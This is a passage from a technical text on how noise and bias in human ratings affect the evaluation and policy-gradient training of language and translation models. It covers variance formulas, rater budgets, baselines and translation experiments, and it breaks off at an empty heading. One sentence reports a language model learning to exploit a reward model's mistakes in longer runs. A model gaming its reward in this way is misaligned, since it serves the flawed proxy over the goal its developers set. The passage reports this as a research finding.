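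Treating the average of a limited number of ratings as the true score may also distort the lines. If a translation that deserves 30 happens to receive only low ratings, its average and spread will both be too small, and it will land near the foot of the tent. Even with 15 raters and a standard deviation of 33.5, the average would typically differ from the expected rating by 8 or 9 points.

### What the fitted noise cannot represent

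In a footnote, Nguyen and colleagues call their noise homoscedastic, by which they mean that it depends only on the true score. Statisticians normally use the word for noise whose spread is the same everywhere, but the standard deviation in this model is 6 at one score and 33 at another. Two translations with a true score of 50 always have the same spread, even if one is a plain sentence that everybody finds mediocre and the other contains an idiom that half the readers misunderstand. Nguyen and colleagues note that real noise probably depends on the sentence too.

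The simulator also doesn't model individual raters. It redraws the noise independently for each rating, so it can't represent a harsh rater who takes 10 points off everything in a session. It can therefore show how scatter affects an algorithm, but not the effect of one strict user or of a mistake that many users share.

Crowd workers may share a mistake, which would make their average rating a poor measure of quality. Nguyen and colleagues want to optimise expert ratings and use the variance model to represent experts, but the data behind it came from non-expert workers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark every error in the output of leading systems, with the whole document in view. Among the Chinese-to-English translations, WMT's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine entries. The same translation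 ranked second of ten by the professionals' error marks, behind only another human translation. Some automatic measures agreed with the professionals better than the crowd did.

Freitag and colleagues studied stronger systems than those available in 2017, and they accept that simple ratings can be informative when translations are poor. The crowd workers had also judged against a reference translation, which can lead them to mark down a good translation for being worded differently. Neither point helps a developer whose model now translates well. WMT has since moved from crowd workers to professional translators.

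### Rounding and harshness

Nguyen and colleagues added two other distortions to represent coarse scales and biased raters. Both are fixed formulas, so the same true score always produces the same distorted score.

The rounding formula divides the scale into g equal steps, with s now running from 0 to 1:

rounded score = round(g × s) / g

With g = 5, a BLEU score of 0.38 becomes 0.4. With g = 1, the only possible scores are 0 and 1, so 0.38 becomes 0. This imitates a rater who gives a thumbs-up to translations scoring above 0.5 and a thumbs-down to the rest. Since most sentence-level BLEU scores are much closer to 0 than to 1, many of the higher steps on any of these scales are rarely used.

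People's ratings of the same item vary, so averaging them can recover some of the information lost to rounding. The formula always gives the same rating for the same score, so repeated ratings cannot distinguish 0.31 from 0.38 when g = 5.

For harshness, the formula raises the score to a power:

skewed score = s^ρ

Values of ρ above 1 represent harsh raters, and values below 1 represent generous ones, whom Nguyen and colleagues call motivational. A score of 0.3 falls to 0.008 with ρ = 4 and rises to 0.74 with ρ = 0.25. Setting ρ to 2 gives the squared ratings in Ji and colleagues' example, which keep the order of outputs but shrink the gaps between poor ones, and ρ = 4 shrinks those gaps much further.

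Nguyen and colleagues took earlier research to suggest that non-experts typically include both harsh and generous raters. The formula, however, uses one value of ρ for everybody, so it simulates a crowd whose members all share the same bias. If instead half the raters have ρ = 2 and half have ρ = 0.5, a translation that deserves 0.3 receives 0.09 from the first half and 0.55 from the second. The average is 0.32, close to the deserved score, but the standard deviation is 0.23. A simulator can reproduce this pattern only if it gives each rater their own bias.

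### Giving each item its own spread

Wein and colleagues introduced the Variance Estimation Toolkit (VET) in 2023 to study how reliably a test can tell which of two AI models is better. For each item, the simulator draws an average and a standard deviation at random from chosen ranges, then draws the item's ratings from a bell curve with those two values. This removes the assumption that raters disagree equally about items with the same average. For example, one item with an average of 50 may have a standard deviation of 5, while another with the same average has a standard deviation of 30.

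The original version used made-up ranges, chosen for convenience. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted the ranges to real data. One source was a Stanford collection of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a five-point scale. They made histograms of the comments' average ratings and spreads, looked for families of curves with a similar shape, and used a program to find the best settings. For the spreads they used a triangular distribution, clipped at zero, with a most likely value of 0.21 and a maximum of 0.45, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

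Five ratings are too few to show the shape of the disagreement about a single comment, so Homan and colleagues kept the bell curve for the second stage in order to assume as little as possible beyond the average and the spread. However, they used a censored normal distribution, which treats the ends of the scale differently. In this model, a rater has a hidden impression that can take any value, and the rating records only the interval into which it falls. An impression beyond either end of the scale counts as the rating at that end.

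This effectively rounds and clips every draw, so the hidden average can differ from the average of the recorded ratings, just as clipping would shift the averages in the translation model. But it suits data in which many comments are not toxic and nearly everybody gives them the lowest rating. It also reproduces the tendency of raters to agree at the extremes without a separate formula. It cannot represent two camps of raters unless they are at opposite ends of the scale, because a bell curve has only one hump.

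To test a comparison, VET simulates a set of human ratings and the responses of two models. Model A draws from the same distributions as the humans, so it is as good as a model can be. Model B draws from slightly altered distributions, which makes it worse by construction, so a sound test with enough data should find the difference. The simulator also mixes the responses of both models to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

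### Many raters or many items?

Homan and colleagues used the fitted simulator to study how a developer should divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. The usual three to five ratings per item were too few for many comparisons, and even five to ten were often too few. When they measured how far each model's average response to an item was from the human average, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference between models. For the same total number of ratings, using fewer items and as many as 100 raters per item could make the test more sensitive.

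Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) recommended the opposite in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, with three translators rating each output, and repeatedly drew smaller evaluations from them. They counted an evaluation as stable if repeating it preserved the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly the first time. Evaluations were consistently more stable with one rater per document than with two raters per document and half as many documents.

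The two results answer different questions. Riley and colleagues rank systems by their average over all items, so an error on one item can cancel an error on another. Suppose expected ratings differ between items with variance V and individual ratings of one item scatter with variance W. If K people rate each of N items, and all the errors are independent, the variance of the overall average is

V/N + W/(NK)

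For a fixed budget of NK ratings, the second term stays the same, while the first grows as N shrinks. With a standard deviation of 20 points for each source and a budget of 1,000 ratings, the average has a standard error of 0.9 points with one rating per item and 2.1 points with ten. Here, it is better to spend the budget on rating more items than on adding raters to the same items.

Homan and colleagues, by contrast, measure the distance between a model's rating and the human average on each item, then add up the distances. Distances have no sign, so errors in the human averages do not cancel across items. If each average is off by about 20 points, that error can hide a 5-point difference between models, however many items there are. With ten raters, the typical error falls to about 6 points. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which one model came closer to the human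 average than the other, adding items helped more than adding raters. Precision on each item matters less for this count because a small change in an item's average often leaves the same model closer.

The raters also differed. Riley and colleagues worked with trained professionals and warn that their advice may not apply to non-experts. But the field has long distinguished averages over items from judgements about single items. In the crowd evaluation by Graham and colleagues, 300 ratings per system were enough to separate the better Spanish-to-English systems from the middling and weak ones, even though individual scores varied at random.

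### Keeping track of who rated what

VET, like the translation model, treats each rating as if it came from a new person. In most datasets, the same people rate many items, and each person's harshness carries over from one item to the next.

Suppose 100 items get five ratings each. Raters' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 10, and the remaining scatter has a standard deviation of 20. If 500 different people give the ratings, the error in the overall average has a variance of (100 + 400)/500, or 1, so the average is typically off by one point. If the same five people rate every item, differences in their harshness are averaged over only five people. The variance becomes 100/5 + 400/500, or 20.8, and the typical error rises to 4.6 points. A simulator that draws every rating independently would give the one-point error for both datasets.

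Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect with real ratings. They used bootstrapping instead of fitted curves. Bootstrapping creates new datasets by drawing items and ratings at random from an existing one, with replacement. It doesn't require assuming bell curves or straight lines, and any camps among the raters carry over into the resampled data.

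They compared three ways of drawing the raters.

- **One set of raters for all items.** The program draws a set of items and a set of raters, and uses those people's ratings of every item. This requires data in which everybody rated everything, such as DICES, a collection of 350 conversations with a chatbot that 123 people rated for safety.
- **New raters for each item.** The program draws the raters afresh for every item from the people who rated it. The ratings are real, but a person's habits no longer connect one item to another.
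- **One set of raters for each batch.** The program first draws batches of items, then items within each batch, and uses one set of raters for the whole batch. This fits the Stanford toxicity data, in which the same people rated 20 comments at a time.

As in VET, model A matched the human ratings and model B was slightly worse, here because Pandita and colleagues changed a fraction of its responses at random. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times for each setting, with total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between 1 and 100 ratings per item. The table gives the smallest budget at which the test detected the difference at p < 0.05. Accuracy means agreement with the most common human label for each item, and distribution error is the average difference between the model's and the humans' shares of each label.

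| Data and measure | Responses changed in B | New raters for each item | Raters kept across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 (p = 0.019) | 5,000 (p = 0.045) |
| DICES, distribution error | 30% | 1,000 (p = 0.020) | 1,000 (p = 0.032) |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | none up to 50,000 |
| DICES, distribution error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
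| Toxicity, distribution error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, distribution error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Keeping track of the raters made the evidence look weaker in every row. On DICES with 30 per cent of the responses changed, the required budget stayed the same, but the p-value for accuracy more than doubled, to just below the threshold. With 20 per cent changed, accuracy no longer detected the difference at any budget. On the toxicity data, the required budget for accuracy rose fivefold. Pandita and colleagues conclude that ignoring rater behaviour makes p-values substantially too low, so researchers overestimate the power of their data.

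The best number of ratings per item also tended to rise. With 30 per cent of the responses changed, the best number for distribution error went from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. A larger group of raters reduces the effect of each rater's habits, whereas adding items for the same few raters does not. Accuracy on the toxicity data was an exception, as one rating per item remained best under both methods.

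The toxicity figures are less reliable than those from DICES because only five people rated each comment, so a simulated panel of 20 has to reuse their ratings. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that this oversampling is an imperfect substitute for a large pool. When they cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values became similar to those from the toxicity data, which suggests that the size of the pool affects the results.

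Some of the extra budget for batches may also be due to duplicate comments rather than raters. Drawing 20 comments with replacement from a batch of 20 yields about 13 different comments on average, while drawing each comment from the whole collection of 107,620 produces hardly any duplicates. The batch method therefore tests the models on fewer distinct items for the same nominal budget, which would raise p-values even if every rater behaved identically. The DICES comparison avoids this problem because both of its methods draw items the same way.

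VET and the resampling methods were built to compare finished models, and neither can be used to train one without changes. Resampling needs existing ratings, but a model in training keeps producing outputs that nobody has rated. VET can generate unlimited ratings, but its simulated items have no text, so it can't be used to decide which of two new translations deserves the higher score. The 2017 model works for training because BLEU provides a score for every new translation. It could represent consistently harsh raters if the program also drew an offset for each simulated rater and applied it to everything that rater scored.

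## What rating noise does to a policy-gradient update

Researchers can use simulated raters to measure how much noise training tolerates, but they can derive part of the answer algebraically. If the errors in the ratings of each output average to zero, the average update stays the same but individual updates vary more. Training then needs more ratings, smaller steps or both.

### The average stays and the scatter grows

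Let R be the expected rating of a sampled output and e the error in one person's rating of it. Let u stand for ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes the output more likely. Statisticians call u the score vector, although it has nothing to do with the scores that raters give. With a baseline b, one rating contributes

(R + e − b) u = (R − b) u + e u

A noise-free rating would give only (R − b) u, so the noise adds e u. For any given output, the score vector u is fixed and the errors e average to zero, so e u also averages to zero. The noise therefore doesn't change the expected gradient.

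The covariance of the update does change. For a given output, (R − b) u is fixed while e averages to zero, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their covariances simply add:

covariance with noise = covariance without noise + average of σ² u uᵀ

Here σ² is the variance of the ratings of one output, and the average is over the outputs that the model samples. The outer product u uᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of components of u, and its diagonal entries add up to |u|², the squared length of u. Rating noise therefore increases the variance, summed over all the model's parameters, by the average of σ²|u|².

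This result holds even when ratings are noisier for some outputs than for others. The expected gradient is therefore still correct with the simulator fitted to crowd ratings, which adds the most noise to middling translations.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a related theorem for tasks that give a reward after each of H steps. They assume independent errors with the same variance σ², and show that noise adds at most

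σ² H W² / (K (1 − γ)²)

to the variance. K is the number of independent trials, γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less, and W² is the average over trials of the largest squared score vector. When a person rates one finished output, H is 1 and γ can be 0, which leaves σ²W²/K. This matches the expression above for K outputs with equal noise.

Rating noise also disturbs the update more when the output is longer. The score vector of a translation is the sum of one vector per word, and these vectors are uncorrelated, so its expected squared length grows with the number of words. The rating multiplies the whole sum, so one careless rating of a twenty-word translation reinforces or discourages all twenty word choices, including those that had nothing to do with the rater's impression.

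### Two translations and one parameter

Suppose a model chooses between two translations, A and B, with expected ratings of 60 and 40. One parameter sets the probability of choosing A through a logistic curve, and both translations currently have a probability of one half. The score vector is then a single number, +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

With a baseline of 50 and no noise, sampling A gives an update of (60 − 50) × 0.5 = 5, and sampling B gives (40 − 50) × (−0.5) = 5. Both updates equal the true gradient, so one sample is enough to find it.

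To account for human disagreement, the formula from Nguyen and colleagues gives a standard deviation of 26.8 points at an expected rating of 60 and 25.6 points at 40, or about 26 on average. Multiplying by 0.5 gives an update with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 13. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 35 per cent of single ratings push the model towards the worse translation.

Averaging n ratings divides the standard deviation by √n. Reducing it from 13 to 2.5, half the gradient, takes (13/2.5)² ratings, or about 27. The averaged update then points the wrong way about 2 per cent of the time.

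This calculation depends on rating errors averaging to zero. If the simulator clipped its ratings to the scale, they would average about 59.3 and 40.6 instead of 60 and 40. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 18.7 and the gradient from 5 to 4.7, and averaging more ratings would not correct this. Harsh raters can shrink the gradient further. At the simulator's harshest setting (ρ = 4), scores of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.13 and 0.03, and the gradient falls to 2.6 on the 100-point scale.

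If the ratings of an output are off by δ on average, the expected update gains an extra term, the average of δu, which pushes the model towards outputs that raters overrate. Timor and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the update is its variance plus the squared length of this extra term. The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/K, but the extra term does not shrink. A δ that is the same for every output adds nothing to the expected update, because the score vectors of sampled outputs average to zero.

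### The limits of a baseline

Subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient estimate, because the score vectors average to zero. In the two-translation example, a baseline can remove all the variance except the part due to rater noise.

| Baseline | Variance without noise | Variance added by noise | Total | Ratings for a standard error of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 625 | 169 | 794 | 127 |
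| 40 | 25 | 169 | 194 | 31 |
| 50 | 0 | 169 | 169 | 27 |

Without a baseline, A gives an update of 30 and B gives −20, for an average of 5. A baseline of b = 50 makes the two updates equal. It does not change the noise column, because the noise term e u does not contain b.

The top row also shows how a poor baseline can hide the effect of noise, since adding noise raises the standard deviation only from 25 to 28. In a small control problem, *Bayesian policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms* (2026) reports that random noise added to the rewards slightly increased the error of the gradient estimates. The increase would be small if other sources of variance were already large, and the same noise might not be minor once a good baseline had removed them.

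*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of a policy gradient into three parts, which come from the situations the model meets, the action it takes in each, and everything random that happens afterwards. A baseline affects only the part due to the choice of action, even if the baseline itself depends on the action and needs a correction term to keep the average update right. So a developer who knew the exact expected rating of every output still couldn't use a baseline to remove the variance caused by raters' disagreement.

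On a simulated walking task, Tucker and colleagues found that randomness after the action contributed much more variance than an action-dependent baseline could still remove. That randomness came from later events in the simulation, not from raters. They also found that learned baselines left far more variance than exact ones, so improving the ordinary baseline would help more than making it depend on the action.

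Noisy ratings also make a good baseline harder to learn. Suppose the model samples two translations for a prompt and uses each one's rating as the baseline for the other. In the example, the average of the two updates has a variance of 194, compared with 84.5 for two ratings with a fixed baseline of 50. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, make the same criticism of baselines computed from small groups of answers. They instead keep a running estimate of the expected reward for each prompt, and subtract its value from before the current answer so that the baseline is independent of that answer. It pools rewards from earlier rounds, but has to discount old ones as the model changes.

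### Smaller steps, larger batches and drift

A noisier gradient slows training because the algorithm cannot safely move as far on it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derive by how much. They define a noise scale, which in its simplest form is

noise scale = total variance of one sample's gradient / squared length of the true gradient

For a batch of B samples, the best step size is the best noise-free step size divided by (1 + noise scale/B), and the best possible improvement per step shrinks by the same factor.

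A gradient of 5 and a variance of 169 give a noise scale of 6.8. In a one-parameter problem with these values, the best step from a single rating is 13 per cent as large as the best noise-free step and makes 13 per cent as much progress. Progress per step rises to about half the noise-free rate with seven ratings and to 80 per cent with 27. Further ratings add little. A step more than twice the best size can make the model worse on average, so a step size that worked with clean rewards may be unstable with human ones.

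The derivation approximates the objective by a simple curve around the current parameters, and McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge that it makes many unfounded assumptions. But they found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch size to within an order of magnitude in tasks from image recognition to video games.

Real language models have many more outputs and parameters than the two-translation example, and their gradients are noisy even when the rewards are not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt and no human raters. If a measured gradient is mostly noise, its length should roughly halve each time the batch size quadruples. It fell almost that fast as the batch grew from 64 to 1,024 prompts, and the decline flattened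 only at the largest sizes, most clearly between 2,048 and 4,096. So the updates were mostly noise even when they averaged thousands of answers. Human raters would add to that noise and probably make even larger batches worthwhile.

Larger batches help only if the step size grows with them. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts and kept the step size fixed, the model needed 67 per cent more answers to reach the same performance. When they also raised the step size by a factor of √2, the model learned about as much per answer as before. *Two Clocks* (2026) adds that the largest useful batch shrinks as the step size grows, so the noise scale alone does not determine it.

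The square-root rule applies to Adam, the optimiser that most developers use. Adam divides each step by the gradient's recent typical size, which partly protects it from rating noise. If noise dominates the gradient and the noise's standard deviation doubles, Adam roughly halves the step. But the variance has quadrupled, so the best step is only a quarter as large, according to the formula from McCandlish and colleagues. A developer who moves from clean to noisy ratings should therefore still expect to lower the learning rate.

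Noise also makes a model drift even when neither translation is better. Suppose both translations have an expected rating of 50, and the algorithm makes 100 updates from one rating each with a step size of 0.005. Each update moves the parameter by about 0.005 × 13 in a random direction, so after 100 updates it is typically 0.65 from where it started. This turns equal probabilities into roughly 66 and 34 per cent. If the expected ratings were 60 and 40 instead, following the exact gradient for the same 100 steps would raise the probability of the better translation to about 87 per cent.

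Smaller steps reduce drift but make training take longer. Halving the step size and doubling the number of updates keeps the expected progress the same and reduces the drift by about 30 per cent.

Drift occasionally helps. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes a three-choice task in which the policy initially assigned nearly all its probability to one choice. A modified policy gradient escaped this state when the rewards were noisy, because the noise made the policy follow a random walk. Without noise, no method in the comparison escaped.

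### The same noise matters more as the model improves

In the two-translation example, let p be the probability of the better translation and Δ the gap between the expected ratings. With the best possible baseline, the noise scale is

σ² / (p (1 − p) Δ²)

When the model samples the better translation with probability p = 0.5, an update needs 27 ratings to bring its standard error down to half the gradient. It needs 75 when p is 0.9 and about 680 when p is 0.99. The number rises even though the raters are just as consistent, because the model samples the worse translation less often and most ratings therefore give little information about the difference between the two.

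Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found the same tendency in control problems simple enough for exact calculation. Their ratio is also the variance of the gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the true gradient. It typically rose as the policy approached its optimum, and could grow without limit as the policy's actions became nearly deterministic. Training could approach such a policy with exact gradients but often failed to converge with sampled ones.

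Their estimator used no baseline and their rewards contained no rating noise, so the effect can occur without human disagreement, although disagreement would add to it. Razin and colleagues point out that language models are less extreme, since they rarely put nearly all their probability on one output. But if progress stalls late in training, the batches may be too small to detect the remaining differences, and the model may still have room to improve. McCandlish and colleagues likewise found that the noise scale grew during training.

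### More raters or more outputs?

A developer with a fixed rating budget must choose whether to have several people rate each output or spread the ratings over more outputs, and whether to pay more for better raters. Timor and colleagues show that, for a given budget, rating noise contributes least to the update when the cost of a rating times its variance is as small as possible. By this criterion, an expert who charges four times as much as a crowd worker is worth hiring only if the expert's ratings have less than half the standard deviation.

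Averaging m people's ratings of each output requires m times as many ratings and divides the variance from rating noise by m. Five ratings of one output therefore reduce the effect of rating noise on the update as much as one rating of each of five outputs. But updates also vary because the model samples different outputs, and only sampling more outputs can reduce that variation.

To include both effects, let V be the variance of the noise-free update between outputs, and S the variance that one person's rating noise adds. With m raters, the update from one output has a variance of V + S/m. A budget of B ratings covers B/m outputs, so the variance of their average is

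(V + S/m) / (B/m) = (mV + S) / B

The variance is lowest at m = 1, with one rater per output. In the two-translation example with a baseline of 40, V is 25 and S is 169, so a hundred ratings give a variance of 1.9 with one rater per output, 2.9 with five and 4.2 with ten. With the perfect baseline of 50, V is zero and the number of raters per output makes no difference. Real tasks have many outputs and prompts, so V is never zero.

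The answer changes if a new output is expensive. Suppose producing one costs as much as c ratings, for instance because the output is the result of a long experiment. Each output then costs c + m, and the variance becomes

(V + S/m) (c + m) / B

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives

m = √(cS/V)

With the same V and S, an output that costs as much as one rating should get two or three raters, and one that costs as much as four ratings should get about five. If the formula gives a value below 1, one rater is best. This is usually the case for chatbots and translation systems, which can produce a text for far less than it costs to have a person read it.

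There is a similar trade-off between using more prompts and sampling more answers per prompt. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a fixed total number of answers and a given baseline, gradient variance is lowest with one answer per prompt. In their test with a 7-billion-parameter model, sampling eight answers per prompt consistently gave noisier gradients than sampling one answer to each of eight times as many prompts, especially when the prompts came from several domains. Combined with the rater formula, this suggests using a new prompt for every rating, unless the algorithm needs several answers per prompt to compute its baseline.

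*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) considers the case in which a new prompt takes more computation than another answer to an old one. The best number of answers per prompt then grows with the two-thirds power of the ratio between these two amounts of computation, not the square root. The exponent differs because the paper minimises a conservative bound on the error instead of the variance itself. Under either exponent, the number of answers per prompt should rise only moderately, even when new prompts take much more computation.

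In a related result for supervised learning, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that when examples are cheap and annotations expensive, labelling many examples once each is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly, provided the workers' quality is above a threshold.

This is consistent with the evaluation studies that recommend 25 or even 100 raters per item, because those studies needed an accurate average for each item. A policy gradient needs only a weighted average over many outputs, in which the errors cancel. The same is true of ranking whole translation systems, for which Riley and colleagues found one rating per document best.

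Training tolerates consistent harshness in a rater, although this harshness raised the cost of evaluation when Pandita and colleagues kept track of raters. A rater's constant offset multiplies score vectors that average to zero in a policy gradient, so its effect shrinks as that person rates more outputs. Differences in taste do not cancel this way, because they favour some outputs over others. If there are few raters, the model learns their particular preferences.

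The case for one rater also depends on using each rating directly and only once. If an algorithm keeps only the best-rated of several outputs, it will often pick one whose rating was too high by chance, and extra raters would make this less common. Reusing stored ratings breaks the second condition, because each rating has the same error every time it is used.

### How signal spread limits the speed of learning

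These calculations all compare the noise with the gradient, which depends on how much the expected ratings differ. In the two-translation example, the gradient is p(1 − p)Δ. If the expected ratings were 51 and 49 instead of 60 and 40, the gradient would fall from 5 to 0.5, and the number of ratings needed would rise from 27 to about 2,700.

A small spread in rewards would slow training even without noise. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero when the rewards of the model's likely answers have a small standard deviation. Adam doesn't solve this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little spread still contribute little compared with the others.

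Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the initial average reward variance raised to the power of −1/3. If the variance is eight times smaller, the minimum time doubles, and if it is a thousand times smaller, the minimum is ten times as long. They also show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small, which the proof needs because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once training began.

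The limit applies even to a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives all the likely outputs nearly the same score. For simplified models with a separate parameter for each output, Razin and colleagues also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can raise the true reward faster than the accurate one if it gives one good output a much higher score than the rest.

One test of this idea used the language model Pythia-2.8B. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, provided the true reward in place of human judgement. Five reward models were trained on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different mix of Pythia's own outputs and other texts. A sixth ranked all outputs perfectly, but its scores were compressed into a narrow range. After the rewards were rescaled to be comparable, their variance was between 0.31 and 0.63 for the first five models, 0.11 for the sixth and 0.26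 for the true reward.

The compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, or passes over the prompts, a trained reward model did better than the true reward itself. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy correlated at −0.40 with the increase in the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted that increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

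These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to have low variance, so the exact values mean little. The advantage of high variance also faded in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner with a trained reward model and sometimes fell, as the language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the highest true reward.

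### Why noise cannot supply the missing spread

When noise is redrawn, it does not provide the faster training that Razin and colleagues attribute to high reward variance. They mean the variance between expected ratings, which this noise does not change. In the two-translation example, the expected ratings of 60 and 40 have a variance of 100. Adding raters' disagreement raises the variance of the observed ratings to 776, but the expected gradient is still 5.

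Their theorem also assumes exact gradients, as if the algorithm could average over every possible output, so it doesn't account for rating noise. The theorem describes how slowly training must go even with unlimited samples, while the noise determines how many samples an algorithm needs to approach that speed. Multiplying all the ratings by ten doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, because it enlarges the noise as much as the signal.

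Fixed noise increases the spread of the rewards, but not usefully. Suppose the true ratings of two translations differ by 20 points. A log stores one rating for each, with a noise standard deviation of 26, and training reuses these ratings in every pass. The gap between the stored ratings will often be larger than 20 points, which speeds up training. In about 29 per cent of cases, however, the worse translation will have the higher rating, and the model will learn to prefer it.

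## Translation experiments with simulated and real raters

The algebra shows that rating noise leaves the average update correct, but not how much less a real system improves because of the noise. Researchers first measured this loss on machine translation in 2017 and 2018, using recurrent networks far smaller than today's language models. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that all the earlier work they knew of had assumed an algorithm receives exactly the score it is meant to raise. They dropped that assumption and trained on their simulated rater. In 2018, Julia Kreutzer and two sets of colleagues trained translation systems on ratings from real people. Training helped when the ratings came from bilingual students, but not when they were star ratings from an online shop's customers.

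### One sampled translation and a learned baseline

Nguyen and colleagues used an actor-critic algorithm, a policy gradient method in which one network (the actor) translates and a second (the critic) learns to predict the score. This prediction is the baseline.

For each source sentence, the actor samples a single translation, one word at a time. Before each word, the critic uses the source sentence and the words so far to predict the finished translation's rating. The algorithm then subtracts each prediction from the actual rating and makes the corresponding word more or less likely according to the difference. If the rating is 60 and the critic predicted 50 before the first word and 58 before the tenth, the update uses +10 for the first word and +2 for the tenth. Each prediction is a valid baseline because it is made before the word is sampled and so does not depend on it.

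The critic learns from the same ratings by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the scores. Its best prediction is the expected score, so noise in the ratings slows the critic's learning but doesn't push its predictions in a particular direction.

In an earlier design, Nguyen and colleagues used a critic that estimated a value for every possible next word, which let the update use the whole vocabulary instead of only the sampled word. They could not get reasonable results from it. They blame having no reference translations and no score before the translation is complete, and they note that such a critic often overestimates the value of words the actor rarely tries.

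The training data were transcripts of TED talks in German and Chinese, with English translations. Both systems first learned from reference translations of nearly 190,000 sentences. In the rating phase that followed, they saw only the source text of about 165,000 sentences and received one rating per sentence. One pass through these sentences, in batches of 64, made about 2,600 updates. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment five times, because both the sampled translations and the noise were random.

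The experiments measured two outcomes. One was the average true score, before any noise, of the translations the system produced during the rating phase. The other was BLEU on a separate test set, which shows whether the improvement carries over to new sentences. The table gives the results of training on exact scores, next to the same systems' gains from one pass over reference translations of the same sentences.

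| | Starting score | Gain from exact ratings | Gain from reference translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, during the rating phase | 38.26 | 2.82 | 0.07 |
| German, test set | 24.94 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Chinese, during the rating phase | 32.79 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Chinese, test set | 13.73 | 0.86 | 1.18 |

More than 95 per cent of the sentences in the rating phase had already appeared in the first phase, with their reference translations. The gains of 2.82 and 1.08 therefore mainly show how well ratings improve translations of sentences the system has already seen. The test-set gains better measure how much the system learned about translating in general, and by that measure ratings did better than references for German but not for Chinese.

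The overlap also matters for the noise experiments. Nguyen and colleagues trained the critic on translations of those familiar sentences before the rating phase and added noise only once that phase began, so the critic was already a good baseline when the first noisy rating arrived. A system with only noisy ratings would have to learn its baseline from them, and its performance might suffer more.

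### What noise, rounding and harshness cost

Nguyen and colleagues then distorted the scores in three ways, using the formulas for scatter, rounding and skewed raters. The table shows the effect on the average score during the rating phase.

| Distortion | Setting | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | up to about 20% of the human variance | no loss |
| Noise | 100% of the human variance | about 30% smaller |
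| Noise | two or five times the human variance | shrinks quickly, but the system still improves |
| Rounding | steps of 20 points or finer (g ≥ 5) | no loss |
| Rounding | only 0 or 1 (g = 1) | a gain of at least one point remains |
| Skew | most harsh and generous settings | at least 90% of the gain remains |
| Skew | extremely harsh (ρ = 4) | up to 35% smaller |

With as much noise as human ratings have, the gain for German would fall from 2.82 points to about 2.0, and the gain for Chinese from 1.08 to about 0.8. Test-set scores followed a similar pattern. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that variance was the most harmful of the three distortions.

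Rounding to steps of 20 points adds less error than the noise that training tolerated. If true scores fall evenly within each step, the rounding errors have a standard deviation of about 6 points. The noise at 20 per cent of the human variance has a standard deviation of about 11 points for a translation with an average German score. The rounding errors also raise some scores and lower others across the system's many translations.

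Harshness does little harm until it erases the differences between translations. At ρ = 4, a small improvement to a translation that scores 60 raises the reward 27 times as much as the same improvement to one that scores 20. The system then learns almost entirely from sentences it already translates well. The Chinese system had fewer such sentences, which may be why it lost the most.

These losses are measured after a single pass, when the systems were still improving. With exact scores, five passes raised the gains to 6.73 points for German and 4.56 for Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues did not report a noisy run of that length. The 30 per cent loss could therefore mean that noise slows learning, that it lowers the quality the system eventually reaches, or both. The measure also averages over the whole pass, so a slow start lowers a run's average even if the run catches up by the end.

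### Why a 24-point error leaves most of a 3-point gain

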